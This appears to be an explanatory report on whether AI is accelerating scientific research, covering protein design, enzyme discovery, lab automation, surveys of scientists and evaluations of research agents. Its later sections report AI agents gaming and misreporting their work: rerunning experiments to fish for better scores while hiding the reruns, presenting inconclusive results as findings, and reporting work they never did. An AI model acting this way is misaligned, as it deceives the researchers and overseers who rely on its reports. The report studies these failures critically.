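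Anthropic tested whether a general model could run the specialised ones. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a campaign to design minibinders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many medicines do. Claude received long instructions, internet access and public models that design proteins and predict their structures. It chose where on each target the proteins should attach, generated candidates, improved them over several rounds and selected 30 per target. People approved its requests for access and fixed technical faults, but gave no scientific advice after the start.

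Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested the proteins. Of 1,320 designs, 354 attached to their targets, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets with usable data.

| Model and set-up | Time allowed | Designs that attached |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets at once | 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets at once | 48 hours | 26.7% |
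| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 24 hours per target | 35.1% |
| Typical campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | Days to weeks | 10–15% |

A higher success rate means a laboratory has to make fewer proteins. If every design had a 35% chance of working, it would need seven for a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with 24 at 12%. In practice, the rate ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target. None of 90 designs attached to maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip. Opus 4.8 succeeded on TNFα, an inflammation protein that several expert groups have struggled with, but the generally more capable Mythos Preview failed, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

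The comparison with typical campaigns isn't controlled, because no human team worked on the same targets with the same resources. Claude could use up to 12,500 hours on high-end chips in each 48-hour session, or about 260 chips running non-stop. Few university laboratories could afford that. The instructions were about 30,000 tokens long and contained a good deal of expert knowledge, and researchers had already studied most of the targets extensively. The campaign is good evidence that a general model can do the computational part of this work by itself, but weaker evidence that it does the work better than specialists.

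It also shows how much time faster design can save. If a specialist takes three weeks to design the proteins and the laboratory takes four weeks to test them, designing them in two days cuts the total from 49 days to 30. Making the design stage more than ten times as fast therefore makes the whole process about 1.6 times as fast.

### An enzyme with no known function

Anthropic set up its own biology laboratory in spring 2026 and announced a discovery in September. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, reports that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 sequences and found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The system centres on a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026). Repeated sequences nearby resemble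 those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's researchers gave the agents only high-level direction, then tested the finding in the laboratory.

Claude's discovery of an enzyme system is closer to the discoveries in mathematics than the protein designs are, because nobody had told Claude what to find, but it is at a much earlier stage. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that the system's function is still unknown, and *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) notes that it may turn out to have no use. Scientists first noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and did not turn them into a gene-editing tool until 2012. AI agents could search DNA databases for thousands of such oddities in a week, but finding out what each one does would take experiments.

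### Robots and instruments in chemistry

Automated laboratories are older than ChatGPT. In 2020 Andy Cooper's group at Liverpool reported on a mobile robot that moved between ordinary laboratory instruments and ran 688 experiments in eight days. The group was looking for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and the robot found some six times as active as those it started with. An algorithm chose each batch of experiments based on the results so far. It could vary ten ingredients and conditions but contained no chemical knowledge, so it could not suggest others.

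A language model can suggest one, because it was trained on the literature. It can also turn a chemist's request into instructions for the equipment, and in January Cooper's group was beginning to find language models useful for directing robots. In February OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a large trial of the whole loop. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making proteins without living cells, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds they tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The trial covered only one protein, and people still had to prepare and load the materials. With so many attempts, an ordinary algorithm might also have found improvements, so we can't tell from the result how much GPT-5's knowledge contributed.

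Anthropic also had Claude Opus 5 interpret measurements. To confirm what a compound is and how pure it is, chemists use nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows where a molecule's hydrogen atoms are, and a second technique that separates the sample and weighs its components. From the raw files and a short request, Claude produced both analyses within 23 minutes. It calculated a purity of 96.4%, compared with the 96.33% found by the laboratory that supplied the files. It also proposed a follow-up test that the laboratory had independently run. When Claude interpreted the results of that test, it first reported that four peaks had disappeared, then corrected the number to two.

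How much time this saves depends on what you compare it with. Anthropic says that a chemist typically needs 30 to 60 minutes per sample, but the laboratory's records show about two minutes of hands-on work for each magnetic resonance spectrum. The finished report arrived four days after the first measurement, mostly because samples wait in a queue. An automatic analysis would shorten that wait even if it took longer than the chemist does. But this was only one routine sample, and a chemist would want to know how often Claude misreads a difficult one.

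### From a molecule to a medicine

A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to develop. Claude's protein designs and chemical analyses could help with the first stage, finding and refining a molecule that acts on the target. Companies then test the molecule in animals and in three phases of human trials.

One of the best trial results for a drug designed with AI came before Weil's forecast. Insilico Medicine used its own specialised software, not a general chatbot, to choose a target for a fatal lung-scarring disease and design a drug called rentosertib. In a trial published in June 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 ml on the highest dose and fell by 20 ml on the placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger, longer trial is needed to show whether the benefit is real and lasts.

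If AI cut the time to find and refine a molecule from four years to one, a drug that now takes 12 years would take nine, which is 1.3 times as fast. The next stage to speed up is making and testing compounds, which Weil's new company, Warp Sciences, wants to automate. The length of animal studies and human trials depends on how quickly bodies respond and, for human trials, on how long it takes to recruit patients.

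AI could do more for medicine by making trials succeed more often. About one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved. If better choices of target and molecule raised this to two in ten, companies would get twice as many medicines from the same number of trials, though each would take as long as before. A minibinder that attaches well is only a first step towards that, because drugs often fail in trials when the target matters little to the disease or when the drug harms another part of the body.

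## Does research go faster with AI?

Scientists say AI saves them most of a working day each week, but there is much less evidence that their projects finish sooner. In fields that depend on experiments, many scientists have more ideas than their laboratories can test. The best evidence of a speed-up comes from AI research, which is closer to programming than to biology.

### What scientists say they save

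Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 40 hours a week, this means doing 40 hours of work in 33, or working about 1.2 times as fast.

That would be a useful gain, but people estimate such savings badly. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had cut their working time by 20%, but it had increased that time by 19%. An equally large error would eliminate the seven hours the scientists reported saving. The scientists are probably not that far off, since models have improved a great deal since METR's trial, but no one timed their work. Most of the study's researchers also work at Google, which develops AI for scientists.

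The scientists also reported spending a lot of time checking AI's output. If a model takes five minutes to write an analysis script that would have taken a biologist two hours, and she spends 50 minutes checking it, she saves 65 minutes but may remember saving nearly two hours. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests. For the same kind of task, they did this more often when the request required more expertise. AI may therefore save scientists the least time on the work they find hardest.

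Scientists' expectations are even weaker evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains that the 250 scientists in the survey were asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Nearly all of them expected AI to make it happen sooner, but they could have given that answer even if AI had not yet saved them any time.

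### Why saved hours may not shorten a project

In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. This is consistent with AI speeding up thinking more than testing.

Suppose coming up with ideas takes 20% of a project's time and experiments take the other 80%. If AI makes that first step ten times as fast, the project takes 2% + 80% = 82% of its former time, so it is only 18% shorter. Even if ideas came instantly, the project would be only 20% shorter.

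A laboratory with a backlog of untested ideas may gain nothing from having AI generate more. If a team thinks of 12 good ideas a year and can test 10, its backlog grows by two a year. If AI triples the number of ideas to 36, the team still tests 10 and its backlog grows by 26 a year. Its members could truthfully say in a survey that AI saves them hours every week, even though the team tests no more ideas than before.

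The team would benefit if AI helped it choose which ideas to test. If better choices raised its usual success rate from two in ten experiments to three, it would get 50% more successful results without running any experiment faster. This requires a model that can tell promising ideas from poor ones, an ability Weil's "epistemological humility" would have to provide. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that selection has to start before ideas reach the laboratory, because every model call and simulation also costs money. It recommends weighing an idea's plausibility, the cost of pursuing it and how much the result would reduce uncertainty.

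The backlog figures don't prove that AI is responsible. Backlogs may have been growing for years, and the survey had no comparison group of scientists without AI. But other evidence also suggests that AI is responsible. Anthropic found that scientists hardly used Claude for the tasks it rated least suited to AI, which include most physical work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, says the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. In Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the survey, said that tasks AI "may not yet be very good at" still constrained discovery.

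Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make this argument about society as a whole in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will do more to determine when people benefit. In medicine, for example, AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. They complain that people who notice this often don't go on to ask whether drug testing can also become faster, for instance by doing more of it in simulation or by reforming how regulators work.

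This is a fair criticism of the pipeline example, which assumes that the experiments can't change. If simulations could replace half of the experimental work and took hardly any time, the project would take 2% + 40% = 42% as long as before. That would make it about 2.4 times as fast, compared with 1.2 times when AI speeds up only the ideas. Most of the possible gain is therefore in experimental work, where AI has so far helped least.

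### More papers on fewer topics

Publication records cover far more scientists than any survey and don't depend on memory. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to identify which of 41.3 million natural science papers relied on AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations.

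Scientists who took up AI may already have been more productive, or have worked in larger and richer groups, so these numbers don't show that AI tripled anyone's output. The papers also go back decades, so "AI" here mostly means older kinds of machine learning rather than chatbots.

Hao and colleagues also found that the range of topics scientists studied shrank by nearly 5% with the use of AI. One likely reason is that AI works best where data is already plentiful, which draws researchers to the same well-studied questions. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues also reported a shift towards safer questions. AI could therefore help individual scientists publish more while making it less likely that anyone explores a neglected area.

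Paper counts have become harder to interpret now that a model can write much of a paper. Preprints in theoretical high-energy physics rose by about 30% in a year, but discoveries may not have risen as much. Researchers also can't reliably measure AI's effect by comparing papers that disclose AI use with those that don't, because many scientists use AI to write without disclosing it.

Peer review was unreliable at separating good papers from bad ones even before ChatGPT. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, judged the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. More submissions will probably make this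 worse, which is partly why STOC limited how many papers each author can submit.

Unreliable review also makes it easy to exaggerate what AI can do. If each of a system's papers has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted (1 − 0.9²⁰). It can then announce the acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

### Giving an agent the whole project

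Kirgis and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing graders who knew the subject intimately. They took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave them to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents could use the internet, but the answers weren't on it. The original authors, who had worked on the questions for months, then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

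One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect failures in one type of neural network. For each, the agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model access, and extra computing power for its experiments. It did all the engineering without human help. According to 虎嗅网, it ran hundreds of experiments within days and noticed some of its own hallucinations. But the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

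The agents started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, then tested them on small datasets they had put together by hand or generated artificially. They presented inconclusive results as substantive findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They finished with hours to spare and more than half of the $3,000 unspent, although neither paper met the agent's own standard.

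Weil had suggested using a model to criticise its own work, and the agents did have AI reviewers. These reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, and in dozens of rounds they never recommended acceptance. The criticism was good enough in this case, but the agents responded by adding caveats when they needed to redesign the research.

Some experts objected that the software around the model gave it too little guidance, and that tighter controls would prevent some of the failures. But Kirgis and colleagues had repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, OpenAI's Codex, and saw nearly all the same problems, so the software probably doesn't explain most of them. The small number of projects is a bigger limitation. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question.

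Epoch AI set a task with a numerical score, so its result depends less on reviewers' opinions. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. Researchers had recently published SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own previous mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

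Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement over the starting point, but it slowed training. When Epoch compared the methods after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from bending the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable's method reached 2%, effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and picking the best scores. Training involves chance, so a useless method will sometimes do well. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average without any real improvement. Both models' reasoning showed awareness of this. Fable described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Anyone using the results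 would first have had to examine every run.

The test was rather harsh because Owen and Bye compared the models with a human success. Most new training methods presumably fail, and a human team with the same 3,000 hours and no knowledge of SDPO might not have found anything as good. But lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, later models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, still couldn't fully match its result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several experiments went badly.

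Agents have also struggled outside AI research. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) tested them on unpublished follow-ups to existing papers in fields including plasma physics, computational chemistry and materials science. Scientists at US national laboratories suggested the follow-ups and listed the conditions that a good one would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each, and none of the 135 met all the conditions. This is a strict standard, since missing one condition was enough to fail. More worryingly, 114 of the papers (84%) failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

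Results are better on shorter pieces of work. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades their work by the standards it applies to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%.

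None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. They tended to stop at their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings and rated their own output above better work by people. A colleague still has to find the errors in a report that is 82% right, so it saves less than 82% of the time it would take to write.

### Are checkable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

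The failures of these agents are surprising after the proofs of 2026, since one might expect an AI system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis to be able to write an acceptable conference paper. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to check and its performance on open-ended work. Lean can check each step of a proof, so an agent can keep trying until it succeeds, and developers can train models on the outcome. But no program can check whether a hypothesis is interesting, or whether an agent should abandon a month's work and start again. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap, because hardly any problem is harder than the Riemann hypothesis.

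*Benchmarking AI's Research Taste in Empirical Political Economy* (Hall and Myers, 2026) supports this distinction. It compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to choose better questions. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had agents try to improve a measurable score. Stronger models chose better experiments and interpreted noisy results more carefully, but none produced a fundamentally new method.

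However, AI agents can fail even at work that is easy to check. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), its agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs. They failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. Engineers can test that software too, so the agents must have failed for some other reason.

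There is good evidence for a gap but weaker evidence that it is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to repeat the same open-ended tests with successive models, as Kapoor and colleagues plan to do. The early signs are mixed. Fable's score on Epoch's staff tasks rose by 17 points between versions 5.1 and 5.2, if the October and November tests are comparable, while the score for OpenAI's best model didn't change. Owen and Bye say recent models did far better on their task than models would have done a year earlier. According to an analysis that Hall and Myers mention, AI's ability to direct its own research has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds that of human experts.

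The best reply to Kapoor and colleagues is that AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do all of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct attempt to measure the speedup. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace to roughly 1.8 times the old one.

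METR doesn't work for Anthropic, and it measured results, whereas the surveys asked for impressions. But it could only compare Anthropic with its own past, because there is no version of the company that worked without AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. The benchmark scores come mostly from tasks with clear answers, where Kapoor and colleagues already accept that progress has been fast.

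Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and says she thinks METR's report shows that Anthropic has already reached "dramatic acceleration." Anthropic's safety policy defines this as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in November that it might be about to reach this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls that extrapolation naive.

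METR's estimate can be right despite the agents' failures. Suppose engineering takes 60% of the time in an AI research project, and choosing questions and judging results take the other 40%. If agents make the engineering five times as fast and don't help with the rest, the project takes 12% + 40% = 52% as long, which makes it about 1.9 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, even though the agents in this example have no research judgement.

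The same calculation gives a much smaller gain for a biologist. If code and data analysis take 10% of her two-year project and the rest is mostly laboratory work, agents that do the computing five times as fast shorten the project by 8%, or about two months.
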